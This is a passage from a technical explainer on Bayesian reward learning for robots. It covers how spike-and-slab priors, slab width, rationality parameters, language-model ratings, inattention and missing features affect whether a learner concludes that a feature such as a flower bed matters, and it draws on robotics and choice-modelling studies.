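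### Eight detours out of eight

Now suppose the person had gone round the bed on all eight walks. The data are then separated, and the Lindley–Bartlett effect disappears:

| Slab width | Bayes factor | Inclusion probability | Mean weight if included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 0.97 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 102 | 0.99 | −9.6 |
| 100 | 125 | 0.99 | −81 |

A hugely negative weight fits seven detours and one crossing badly because it makes the crossing almost impossible, but a weight of −1,000 fits eight detours perfectly. As the slab widens in the eight-detour case, nearly all of its negative half gives the walks a probability near 1, and nearly all of its positive half gives them a probability near 0. The marginal likelihood therefore approaches 1/2, and the Bayes factor approaches (1/2)/(1/256) = 128.

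The width still matters, but now it determines how much the robot thinks the person minds. At width 100, the averaged penalty for crossing is about 81 after eight detours, but 0.31 after seven detours and one crossing. That one different choice changes the robot's behaviour from taking almost any detour around the flowers to nearly ignoring them, which is a good reason to avoid very wide slabs even when the inclusion probability looks safe.

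*Comparison between Suitable Priors for Additive Bayesian Networks* (2018) reports that separation is surprisingly common in applied logistic regression and more likely in small samples. It also warns that a popular remedy, removing predictors until the separation disappears, often removes the strongest ones. A robot that did this would drop the flower bed as a feature because the person avoided it too consistently.

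A better remedy is to keep the feature and penalize large values of its weight. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) discusses a penalty that produced finite estimates for separated data in extensive numerical studies. With one weight and eight identical choices, this penalty has the same effect as adding half a detour and half a crossing to the data. The estimate becomes −ln(8.5/0.5), or −2.8, which agrees with the mean under the slab of width 2.

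### A width in what units?

In reward learning, the prior's effect also depends on the rationality parameter β, because the robot can infer only the product of the weight and β from the human's choices. A slab of width 2 on the weight has width 2 on that product if β = 1, but width 20 if β = 10. With the same slab in the program and the same eight walks, seven of them detours, the flower bed's inclusion probability is 0.79 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 10 and 0.13 at β = 50. An engineer who sets β high because the demonstrator is an expert therefore makes the robot less likely to conclude that the flower bed matters, perhaps without realising it.

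Regression has a similar problem, commonly solved by making the slab's variance proportional to the variance of the noise. Porwal and Raftery (2022) use such slabs, called g-priors, in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*. This keeps the slab's width the same relative to what the data can measure. For rewards, the slab can similarly go on β times the weight, so that its width corresponds to how reliably the person chooses. At width 2, a person whose preference is one standard deviation from zero picks the preferred option 88% of the time.

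That works for one person whose consistency stays the same. If several people share a reward but differ in consistency, the learner needs a scale that doesn't depend on β. The engineer can fix the weight of a reference feature, such as −1 for each metre walked, and have the learner infer β from how reliably people take shorter routes. The slab on the flower bed is then measured in metres, and the engineer can ask people how far they would walk to spare the flowers. The learner can't infer β this way from the eight walks, because the two routes were equally long. The engineer can also give β its own prior, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do, but this works only if the engineer considers the two priors together, since a vague prior on β has the same effect as a vague slab.

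### Changing the prior odds to match the width

Dellaportas and colleagues propose to leave the slab wide and compensate in the prior over structures. They set

prior probability of a structure ∝ p × cᵈ

where d is the number of included features, p is a baseline probability, and c is the slab's width relative to a slab that carries as much information as one observation. Each included feature divides the marginal likelihood by roughly c, so multiplying the prior by c cancels the penalty.

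For the flower bed, a walk by an indifferent person gives 1/4 of a unit of information about the weight, so the reference width is 1/√(1/4) = 2. With equal baseline probabilities, the adjusted inclusion probability is 0.79 at width 2 and 0.88 at both width 10 and width 100. The result is now stable, but at width 100 the robot must start out 98% sure that the bed matters.

The adjustment also goes wrong when the data are separated, because there is no penalty to cancel. Its derivation assumes a regular likelihood, which separated choices don't have. After eight detours out of eight, the adjusted posterior odds in favour of the bed are 35 at width 2, about 510 at width 10 and about 6,300 at width 100, and they keep rising as the width grows.

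Dellaportas and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated observations with 15 candidate variables, two of which had an effect. When all structures had equal prior probability, the inclusion probabilities changed across the whole range of slab widths. Under the adjusted prior, they were stable for every slab wider than the reference. However, the most probable structure was still always wrong, because it included a third variable that had no effect.

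In another of their examples, the adjustment has the odd effect of penalising good prior information. They analysed records of obesity, hypertension and drinking for 491 people, and earlier studies had suggested a link between drinking and hypertension. With equal prior probabilities, the structure with only that link had a posterior probability of 0.4% under a default slab and 92% under a slab based on the earlier studies. With the adjusted prior, its posterior probability was 0.4% or less under every slab. But under the slab based on the earlier studies, the adjustment formula gave all structures with the link a combined prior probability below 1 in 10,000, because it penalises narrow slabs.

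Villa and Walker object to taking the width to infinity. In that limit, the adjusted prior assigns zero probability to a weight of zero, but the posterior assigns it a positive probability (0.12 for the flower bed), which Bayes' theorem doesn't allow. They conclude that the width must be finite and choose it based on an acceptable false positive rate. For one normally distributed measurement, a 5% false positive rate, and a rule that rejects a weight of zero when its posterior probability is below 5%, their method gives a width of 2.11 standard errors.

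To run the same check on the flower bed, suppose the robot starts from even odds and counts a feature as relevant when its inclusion probability exceeds 1/2. At widths 2 and 10, seven matching choices out of eight are enough for the feature to count, and an indifferent person will produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. At width 100, all eight choices must match, which happens 0.8% of the time with an indifferent person.

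An engineer can also put a prior on the width itself. *Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (Clyde, 2023) lists several such priors for regression. With equal probabilities on widths 2, 10 and 100, the flower bed's Bayes factor is the average of its values at those widths, about 1.8, and its inclusion probability is 0.64. In Dellaportas and colleagues' regressions, one prior of this kind gave similar answers over a wide range of settings. But in the SAT example, two vague priors on the width still led to noticeably different inclusion probabilities. The blog's author concluded that slabs should contain real information, from earlier data if possible.

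### How many features should the learner expect?

The prior over structures matters too, even when every slab is well chosen. Giving each feature an independent inclusion probability of 1/2 makes all structures equally probable, but it favors a middling number of features because most structures include about that many. With 20 features, this prior gives a 96% probability that between 6 and 14 of them matter, and only a 0.13% probability that three or fewer do.

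The beta-binomial prior treats the inclusion probability as unknown. In its simplest form, it starts with every inclusion probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible, which makes every number of relevant features from 0 to k equally probable. Structures of the same size share their probability equally. With 20 features, the chance that three or fewer matter rises to 4 in 21, or 19%.

Each feature still has a prior inclusion probability of 1/2, but the features are no longer independent. If m of the other features matter, the prior odds that this one does are (m + 1) / (k − m). Put the flower bed on a list of 20, and suppose other data have already settled the remaining 19:

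| Other features that matter | Prior odds for the bed | Inclusion probability after eight walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 19 | 1 to 20 | 0.16 |
| 10 of 19 | 11 to 10 | 0.81 |
| 19 of 19 | 20 to 1 | 0.99 |

If each feature is included independently with probability 1/2, the answer is 0.79 in every row. The beta-binomial learner needs stronger evidence to count a feature when most of the list has proved irrelevant, which makes it less likely to mistake chance patterns for relevant features on long lists.

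This prior also avoids the large penalty that Huggins and Tenenbaum found for a fixed inclusion probability of 1/2. Their bound includes the negative logarithm of the prior probability of the best structure. If three of 1,000 features matter, this term is 693 with a fixed probability of 1/2 and about 26 with the beta-binomial prior.

Porwal and Raftery compared eight priors over structures, each with three kinds of slab. Three used the same inclusion probability for every feature (1/2, a value that set the expected number of features to seven, or a value estimated from the data), and three were beta-binomial versions of these. The other two were complexity priors, which divide a structure's prior probability by k, or by k², for each feature it contains.

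The test used 14 real datasets, each with 14 to 3,116 candidate variables. For each dataset, the researchers built a regression model that fitted the real data well, generated 100 artificial datasets from it, and measured how well each combination recovered the coefficients and the relevant variables. They tested predictions on held-out parts of the real data.

The simplest beta-binomial prior ranked first with every kind of slab. Giving each variable a prior inclusion probability of 1/2 did less well, and the complexity priors, which strongly favor short lists of variables, came last. Porwal and Raftery suggest that the complexity priors left out too many variables, although in theory they should work well when few variables matter. A robot using a complexity prior would probably ignore things that people care about a little. All 14 tests used linear regression, so the ranking might change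 for choice data, but the beta-binomial prior is still the best-supported default.

### When the list describes one thing five times

Neither independent inclusion nor the beta-binomial prior accounts for what the features mean. Suppose an engineer lists five features for the flower bed, such as "on the bed", "wheels on soil" and "flowers under the robot", and all five take the same value on every walk. With independent inclusion at 1/2, the prior probability that at least one of them matters is 31/32, or 97%. After the eight walks it is 99%, compared with 79% when the bed is listed once, and the difference comes only from the repeated listing.

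Statisticians call this problem dilution, because the copies take probability away from everything else on the list. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes the usual correction, which gives the cluster of copies a reasonable prior probability and then divides it among the combinations within the cluster. If the five flower-bed features together get a prior probability of 1/2, spread evenly over their 31 combinations, the posterior probability that at least one matters is 0.77, close to the original answer.

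After the correction, each of the five features has an inclusion probability of only 0.38, so a rule that keeps features above 1/2 would drop all of them, even though the bed probably matters. The learner should therefore report the probability for the cluster as well as for each feature.

*Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) suggests automatically clustering variables whose correlation exceeds a high threshold, such as 0.9. This is risky for rewards. In the sun-and-flowers example, both features would end up in one cluster, and sharing a prior probability of 1/2 between them raises the posterior probability that neither matters from 0.08 to 0.21. But sunshine and flowers are different things, and on another street one will appear without the other. Grouping features by what they measure is safer than grouping them by how they varied in the demonstrations.

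The prior can also include other relations between features. Chipman's *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors* (1996) gives each set of variables a prior probability based on how the variables are related, including interactions, groups and competing versions of the same variable. For example, a robot's prior could make "on the bed when the soil is wet" more probable if "on the bed" is included, or allow only one of several distance measures.

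### Asking a language model which features matter

On a list of a thousand features, nobody will set a thousand inclusion probabilities by hand. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, get them from a language model. The model reads a description of the task and rates each feature's importance from 1 to 5, without seeing the data. The prior inclusion probability of feature j is then

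θⱼ = s × rⱼ^η / (average of r^η over all features)

where rⱼ is the rating, s is the average inclusion probability, and η sets how much the ratings count. At η = 0, every feature has the same probability s.

Suppose the model rates two of a robot's ten features 5 and the other eight 1, and s = 0.2. At η = 1, the prior inclusion probability is 0.56 for each feature rated 5 and 0.11 for each feature rated 1. After the eight walks, the flower bed's inclusion probability is 0.82 if the model rated it 5 and 0.32 if the model rated it 1. Without the ratings, it would be 0.48.

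To guard against bad advice, Skinner and colleagues also treat η as unknown. Their prior puts half the probability on zero and spreads the rest over ten positive values. If most of the features that turn out to matter have low ratings, the posterior moves towards η = 0 and the ratings lose influence. In the ten-feature example, suppose the data establish that only two features matter, both rated 1. That pattern is 5.6 times as probable at η = 0 as at η = 1, and 366 times as probable as at η = 2.

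This protection depends on having enough features with clear answers, but the eight walks are informative about only one. If η is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the language model wrongly rates the bed 1, the bed's inclusion probability is 0.41, so the mistake still does some damage.

Skinner and colleagues simulated regressions with 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, and ratings that ranged from random to perfect. Good ratings reduced the error in the estimated coefficients to about a quarter of what it was without ratings, while random ratings left it almost unchanged. An earlier method, LLM-Lasso, which uses ratings to adjust the penalty on each coefficient, had up to 1.64 times the error of the ordinary LASSO when the ratings were mediocre.

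Those averages don't show that ratings can hurt individual features. With 100 observations and mediocre ratings, features that mattered but were rated 1 had an average inclusion probability of 0.20, down from 0.27 without ratings. That is still far better than LLM-Lasso, which never included them. But a robot's designer should worry most about these features, because people care about them but the language model gives them low ratings.

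The method also helped predict a marker of kidney injury after heart surgery from unpublished hospital records. There were five patient groups, each with between 163 and 265 patients and more than 1,000 candidate features. Ratings from GPT-5.2 reduced the spike-and-slab method's squared prediction error in all five groups, by 5% on average. Asking GPT-5.2 for inclusion probabilities directly, instead of ratings, increased the error in all five. In one group, Skinner and colleagues tried five prompts with five sets of ratings each, and 24 of the 25 sets did better than the version without ratings.

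The language model's ratings had a large effect on which features counted. In the full dataset, they raised the inclusion probability of blood transfusions during surgery from 0.025 to 0.60, multiplying the odds by about 59. Transfusions are a known risk factor, so this is probably an improvement, but most of the support for including them came from the language model rather than the patient data. Nobody has tested the method on learned rewards, where a language model would have to guess what one person cares about instead of recalling medical knowledge.

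### Reporting an answer that depends on the prior

An inclusion probability is hard to interpret without the slab, the rationality parameter and the prior odds used to compute it. Reporting the Bayes factor separately lets readers apply their own prior odds. For example, if the prior odds that the reward depends on the bed are 1 to 19, a Bayes factor of 3.8 gives an inclusion probability of 0.17.

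An analysis should report results for a range of slab widths, not just one. Dellaportas and colleagues plot each variable's inclusion probability against the slab's width, which shows which conclusions are sensitive to it. For the flower bed, with β = 1 and even prior odds, one sentence can replace the plot: the inclusion probability is never above 0.79, stays above 1/2 for every width below about 14, and falls to 0.13 at width 100. If a language model supplied the prior, the analysis should also report the result without the model's ratings, and results from several prompts.

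The choice of prior can also change what a robot does. Suppose going around the flower bed reduces the reward by one unit. A robot that maximises the averaged reward takes this detour when the prior's width is 2, 5 or 10, but drives across the flowers when the width is 1 or 100.

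## Can behaviour show that a feature does not matter?

Before a robot drives across a flower bed, it should have good evidence that the person doesn't mind. A low inclusion probability may come from the prior rather than from the person's behaviour, so it isn't enough. Choices can be evidence of indifference to a feature only if the options differed in that feature and the person was paying attention to it.

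### Features that never varied

If the options never differ on a feature, the Bayes factor is exactly 1 and the feature's inclusion probability stays at its prior value. On each of the eight walks past the flower bed, the routes were equally long, so the inclusion probability for route length stays at 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand such walks.

Small differences in a feature also reveal little about its weight, because the information in a choice shrinks with the square of the difference. If the two routes differed in length by a tenth of a unit, the robot would need about 800 walks to learn as much about the weight on length as it would from eight walks with a difference of one unit.

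A beta-binomial prior can hide this problem. If the bed and length are the only features on the list, the eight walks (seven detours and one crossing) raise length's inclusion probability from 0.50 to 0.60, even though they contain no information about length. The probability rises because the walks suggest that the bed matters, and under this prior each relevant feature makes the others more likely to be relevant. An engineer should therefore check whether a feature varied before interpreting its inclusion probability.

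### Indifferent or not paying attention?

If the person crosses the flower bed on four of the eight walks, they seem indifferent to it, but the strength of this evidence depends on the learner's model of the person. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, the walks prove nothing, because someone with no preferences may act in any way, including exactly like someone who hates crossing flower beds. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that any method guaranteed to recognise a person with no preferences must misjudge some people who have them.

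The Boltzmann model does better because it predicts that an indifferent person will split the walks about evenly. With a slab of width 2, four crossings in eight walks lower the bed's inclusion probability from a prior of 0.50 to 0.25, and 40 crossings in 80 lower it to 0.10.

That calculation assumes the person noticed the flowers. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the source of the coffee-and-laptop example, Merker and colleagues drop this assumption and give each feature its own rationality parameter. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

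P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ))

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the demonstrations take feature i into account. It can be near zero because the person was concentrating on something else, the movement was physically difficult, or the situation gave little chance to show the preference.

Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢwᵢ. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop has wᵢ = 0, and someone who cares but wasn't attending to it has βᵢ = 0. The product is zero for both, so any set of demonstrations is as probable from one as from the other, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish them. Partial attention also distorts the trade-offs between features. A person who gives the laptop half as much attention as the cup makes the same trade-off between them as someone who attends to both equally but cares half as much about the laptop.

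A learner can allow for this in its prior. The last column below assumes a 50% chance that the person gave the flower bed no attention on any of the walks.

| Walks, half of them across the bed | Inclusion probability if the person certainly attended | Inclusion probability with a 50% chance of inattention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 800 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The last column never falls below 1/3, however many walks the robot watches. An inattentive person who cares about the bed is exactly as likely to produce an even split as an indifferent person, so the Bayes factor can't fall below 1/2. If the chance of inattention were 10%, the lower limit on the inclusion probability would be 0.09.

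Possible inattention has much less effect on evidence that a feature does matter. With the same 50% chance of inattention, seven detours in eight walks give an inclusion probability of 0.70 instead of 0.79, and after 70 detours in 80 walks the robot is practically certain that the feature matters. So behaviour alone can show that a feature matters, but to conclude that it doesn't, the learner must also know that the person was attending to it.

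### Looking for features that vary too much

Merker and colleagues built Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method that finds features the person may have neglected and requests new demonstrations of them. It assumes that people keep a feature within a narrow range when they are controlling it. If a cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person was probably controlling the cup's angle but not its distance from the laptop.

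The threshold for wide variation differs between features, so the method first needs a baseline for each one. Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators for every subset of the features, with a high rationality parameter for the features in the subset and zero for the rest. For each subset, they repeatedly draw ten demonstrations and record how much each feature varies. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for when the demonstrator controls it and one for when the demonstrator does not.

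The program then measures each feature's variance in the person's real demonstrations. Each of its hypotheses is a set of features that the person wasn't controlling. To score a hypothesis, the program takes the probability of each feature's observed variance under the "controlled" or "uncontrolled" reference distribution, whichever the hypothesis implies for that feature. It multiplies these probabilities together and then by the hypothesis's prior, and the result is proportional to the hypothesis's probability. If the laptop's variance is four times as probable under the "uncontrolled" distribution as under the "controlled" one, and the prior odds are even, there is an 80% chance that the person wasn't controlling it. The program picks the most probable set. Merker and colleagues note that the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features, but if the prior treats features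 as independent, the program can judge them one at a time and get the same answer.

High variance still doesn't distinguish indifference from inattention, so the method also uses a language model and new demonstrations. The language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. If distance to the laptop, for example, remains and varied widely, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The program then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations. It assumes high rationality for the laptop feature and low rationality for the others in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones.

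A feature that stayed constant because the options never differed in it has a low variance, so the variance test makes it look well controlled. Merker and colleagues list constant features among the causes of underspecification, but their test flags only high variance. Running the simulations in exactly the situations the person faced would help, because the two reference distributions for a constant feature would then be the same and the comparison would favour neither.

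The researchers first tested ASQ on a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup. The reward depended on four features: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more that targeted whatever the robot requested. When one feature was neglected, ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about randomly chosen features, regardless of which feature it was. When two were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on the pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the score was high from the start, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. ASQ also did at least as well as random requests after the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, which GPT-5.2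 had to filter out.

The simulated demonstrators followed the same choice model the learner assumed, so these results mainly show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

### Twelve people and a coffee mug

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Everyone heard all four objectives in advance, and a fixed set of initial demonstrations neglected either the person or the laptop. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and this was always the right one.

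When the robot's explanations named the feature, the new demonstrations raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021, about 2% of the range between the worst and best available trajectories. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered the score by 0.018, and those given after the robot showed its current behaviour lowered it by 0.016.

Much of the benefit came from how the program used the new demonstrations. When it treated them like ordinary ones, the score fell by 0.017 even with explanations. When it applied the special weighting under all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanations had little effect on the average distance participants kept from the named object, though they made participants less careful about the other features. But the weighting is justified only when the program has good reason to believe the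 person was focusing on the named feature, and the explanation provides that reason.

The wording also caused confusion. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others kept the mug as far away as possible. Participants didn't find teaching with explanations significantly less tiring, and only five of the 12 liked it best.

Neither test included a person who was indifferent to a feature that the language model considered relevant. In principle, ASQ could recognise such a person, because the feature would keep varying in demonstrations meant to focus on it, and the program would estimate a weight near zero. But the participants had instructions to care about all four features, so the study tested whether the robot could recover preferences that people had failed to show, not whether it could recognise indifference.

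### Questions instead of demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already had trouble giving them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up from October 2026, Merker and colleagues have the robot show two trajectories and ask which is better. They use the earlier diagnosis to divide the features into three groups, and give each group a different prior on its weights:

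| Group | Centre of the prior | Width of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As narrow as the demonstrations justify |
| Underspecified | None | Flat |
| Irrelevant to the task | Zero | Narrow, but wider if the language model's answers disagree |

The program chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so it tends to choose pairs of trajectories that differ on those features. The Lindley–Bartlett effect makes a flat prior a bad choice for computing the probability that a weight is exactly zero, but this method never computes that probability.

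In simulation, the new prior beat standard active preference learning, which starts from whatever the demonstrations suggest, even where that is wrong. The average gain over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and the largest gain in any combination was 30.8%, after four questions. Just tightening the prior on irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates for the features the demonstrator had neglected.

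In the user study, a simulated demonstrator supplied the poor demonstrations, and 12 participants answered ten questions for each task. Some questions used the new prior, and some came with an explanation that named the neglected feature. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer.

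In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score then declined as the robot asked more questions. The simulated person considered only the named feature when answering, so the robot learned about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

All conditions in the user study used the correct grouping of features, but a real robot has to infer it. In the simulations, the program sometimes put a well-taught feature in the underspecified group, which discarded a good estimate and lowered the score until the answers supplied a new one. The opposite error could be worse. If the language model wrongly labels distance to the laptop as irrelevant, and the robot accompanies every question with an explanation about something else, the program treats every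 answer as independent of that distance. The weight on that distance then stays near zero however many questions the person answers. An engineer could reduce this risk by asking some questions without an explanation.

### Commuters who seem to ignore the fare

Economists have studied the same problem in surveys where people choose between products or journeys. They call features "attributes" and ignoring one "attribute non-attendance". *Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments of Marine Ecosystem Goods and Services* describes two main ways to detect it: asking people what they ignored and inferring it from their choices.

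The usual way to infer that people ignore an attribute is to assume that each person's weight on it is either zero or some common value, and to estimate how many people have each. One earlier study of this type implied that 90% of respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that such figures mix people who ignore an attribute with people who care about it only a little. If the model allows only zero and one large value, it will assign a weight of zero to many people whose weights are small.

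They reanalysed three surveys with a model that still allows zero weights but lets the nonzero weights vary from person to person. The table shows the estimated share of people who ignored each attribute.

| Survey | Attribute | Zero or one common value | Zero or a range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 UK rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| | Average delay | 81% | 48% |
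| 996 UK rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| 915 airline customers | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The model fitted the first survey much better when the zero was replaced with a second common value for it to estimate. The fare weights came out at −11.7 for one group and −0.85 for the other. A weight of −0.85 per pound is easy to mistake for indifference when fares are similar. In a choice between two otherwise identical trips, someone with that weight picks the cheaper one 52% of the time if it saves 10p, but 99% of the time if it saves £5. A robot that treated the weight as zero would do well on the first choice and badly on the second.

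The remaining high figures, for extras such as wifi, are more believable because some people have no use for these extras. Hess and colleagues still warn that people who seem to ignore an attribute may do so only within the survey's range of values, or may only seem to because too few questions gave the attribute a chance to affect their choices.

Other flexible models also give lower estimates of how often people ignore features. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) used a model with 2,048 groups of people and found non-attendance only for waiting time, at about 23%. Even that figure depends on the assumption that nobody likes waiting. Without that assumption, some of the apparent zeros might have been small positive weights.

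### Who is ignoring what?

A robot usually needs to know which features one person cares about, not what share of a population cares about each feature. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *Heterogeneous variable selection in nonlinear panel data models*, give each person a separate spike-and-slab indicator for whether each feature has a nonzero weight. The nonzero weights come from a flexible mixture of normal distributions shared by everyone, so the estimates for people with few choices also use information from other people's choices.

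In one simulation, 1,000 people each made 20 choices, and 10% of the weights were exactly zero. The method estimated that 7% were. But for the weights that really were zero, the average posterior probability of zero was only 24%. Twenty choices per person were enough to estimate roughly how many people were indifferent, but not to identify which ones. A robot with a single user would have even less information, because it couldn't draw on other people's choices.

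Castelein and colleagues also applied the method to about 3,500 people who each made 18 choices between two meals. When four attributes described the meals, an estimated 33% of people ignored cooking time. In the two groups who saw six attributes, the figures were 51% and 61%. It seems unlikely that these groups cared so much less about their time. Longer descriptions probably left people with less attention for cooking time, although they may also have made choices noisier, which would have a similar effect on the estimates. Castelein and colleagues say that ignoring an attribute can mean not considering it or being indifferent to it.

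Here too, the estimated share of zero weights depends on the distribution assumed for the nonzero weights. In the four-attribute group, replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution raised the estimated share, averaged over the attributes, from 17% to 31%.

### Asking people what they ignored

Researchers can also ask people which features matter to them. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, tested this with 916 rail travellers, who made eight choices between trips that differed in fare, travel time, seat reservation, wifi and ticket flexibility, and then said which of the last three they had ignored. The table shows how much their choices implied they would pay for each.

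| Attribute | People who said they considered it | People who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket flexibility | £4.31 | £1.36 |
| Reserved seat | £5.67 | £1.11 |
| Free wifi | £5.02 | £1.00 |

People who said they had ignored an attribute still valued it a fifth to a third as much as the others did, and all three values were significantly different from zero. These are group averages, so some individuals may have ignored the attribute entirely. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting demonstrations. If Hess's results carry over, a "no" would justify a narrower slab and lower prior odds that the feature matters, but not setting its weight to exactly zero.

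In a second stage, the travellers made six more choices without the attributes they claimed to have ignored. This had no systematic effect on how they valued the remaining attributes. Hess therefore advises researchers to include every attribute that may be relevant and let people disregard those that don't matter to them, until the survey becomes a burden. People in the meal choices seemed to neglect more when they saw six attributes instead of four, which suggests that the survey may become a burden early. This matters less for a robot's internal feature list, because the person never has to read it. Hess's advice is sound for that list as long as the prior limits the harm from irrelevant features.

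### Changing attention but not preferences

To separate inattention from indifference, a learner needs a variable that affects one but not the other. Economists face the same problem when people don't claim a benefit, because those people may not have thought about it or may not want it. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) describes the usual solution, which uses some variables that affect only attention and others that affect only the choice. The paper's own model doesn't need a variable that affects only attention, though most models do.

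ASQ's explanations work the same way. Naming the laptop draws the person's attention to it, and if their preferences stay the same, any change in behaviour shows what they wanted all along. But by naming a feature, the robot may also suggest that it ought to matter, so someone who had never minded where the cup went might start avoiding the laptop. The 12-person studies can't rule this out, because the participants knew from the start that they were supposed to keep away from the laptop.

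With enough control over what people see, an analyst can recover both attention and preferences. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves this for a model in which the analyst observes choices from different menus with different sets of visible attributes. When only one option and one attribute are shown, the person chooses the option with the same probability that they attend to the attribute. Adding a second option then reveals which of the two the person prefers on that attribute. A robot watching someone carry coffee can't isolate one attribute like this, because the laptop, the table and the cup are all present at once. The proof also assumes strict rankings, so it doesn't cover a person who is indifferent.

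### What can sparsity settle?

Another possible solution is to assume that few features matter and choose the simplest of the many rewards that fit the behaviour, as Shehab and colleagues do. But counting features doesn't always decide between those rewards. In one of their examples, an agent moves from A to B either because it likes B or because it dislikes A, and each explanation needs one feature. The count also means little unless the learner starts with a fixed list of features. If it can invent its own, it can represent any reward that stays the same over time with a single feature, the reward itself. Shehab and colleagues' rewards change over time, so their count measures how many patterns are needed to describe the changes, not how many things the agent cares about.

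When the feature list is fixed, a shorter list makes the reward easier to identify. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for identifying a reward built from d linearly independent features. With two experts in different environments, the unknowns are the d weights and, for each expert, one value per state. If the experts' policies provide enough independent equations to determine all of these, the learner can recover the weights exactly, including any that are zero. Cao and colleagues prove a similar result without a feature list: observing behaviour under the same reward in two suitably different environments identifies the reward up to a constant.

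These theorems show that behaviour can reveal indifference if the learner knows the experts' policies completely and the environments vary enough. But they assume that the experts respond to every part of the reward with the same consistency. If a person cares about the laptop but neglects it in both environments, the learner will recover a weight of zero in both and wrongly conclude that the laptop doesn't matter.

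A sparse prior also doesn't help with features that never varied. If the prior inclusion probability of route length is 0.10, it stays at 0.10 after any number of walks between equally long routes. The flower bed's inclusion probability can start at 0.50 and fall to 0.10 after 80 evenly split walks. The two inclusion probabilities are then equal, but the Bayes factors are 1 for length and 0.11 for the bed.

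## What happens when a feature that matters is not on the list?

A Bayes factor compares explanations that the learner already has, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. Bayes' theorem normalises over the listed structures, so their posterior probabilities add up to 1 even if every structure fits the person's behaviour badly. With enough data, the probability of the one that fits least badly approaches 1. Averaging over the structures doesn't help, because all of them are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

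Statisticians call this misspecification. A missing feature is its simplest cause in reward learning.

### How sunshine takes the blame

Suppose the robot's list contains sunshine but not the flower bed. The bed's side of the street is sunny in the morning and shady in the evening, and the other side is the reverse, so each walk offers one sunny route and one shady one. The person doesn't care about the sun and usually avoids the flowers. The robot watches 80 walks:

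| | Walks | Went round the bed | Took the shady route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, bed in the sun | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| Evening, bed in the shade | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 71 | 55 |

The robot sees a person choose the shade on 55 of 80 walks. With the usual slab of width 2 and even prior odds, the Bayes factor for sunshine is about 35, so its inclusion probability is 0.97. After 800 walks in the same proportions, the odds that sunshine matters exceed 10²³ to 1. If the bed had been on the list, the 80 walks would have made "bed only" about two billion times as probable as "sun only", but the robot can't make that comparison. In the evening it will drive across the flowers to stay in the shade, although the person did so on only 2 of 20 walks.

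The missing feature also makes the person look erratic. If we fix the size of the weight at 1 and estimate the rationality parameter instead, we get 0.79 when sunshine is the explanation and 2.07 when the bed is. The lower value gives the robot a clue that something is wrong, unless the bed and the sun always coincide, as they did in the earlier examples.

### Ten actions and ten features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a wrong feature list affects a robot that takes orders. A person and a robot play a repeated game. Each round offers ten actions with ten features each, and the feature values are drawn from standard normal distributions. The person knows the ten feature weights, which are drawn from the same distribution and stay fixed across rounds. The person orders one action, and the robot either obeys or picks the action that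 looks best under its estimate of the weights. Its only evidence about the weights is the orders it has received.

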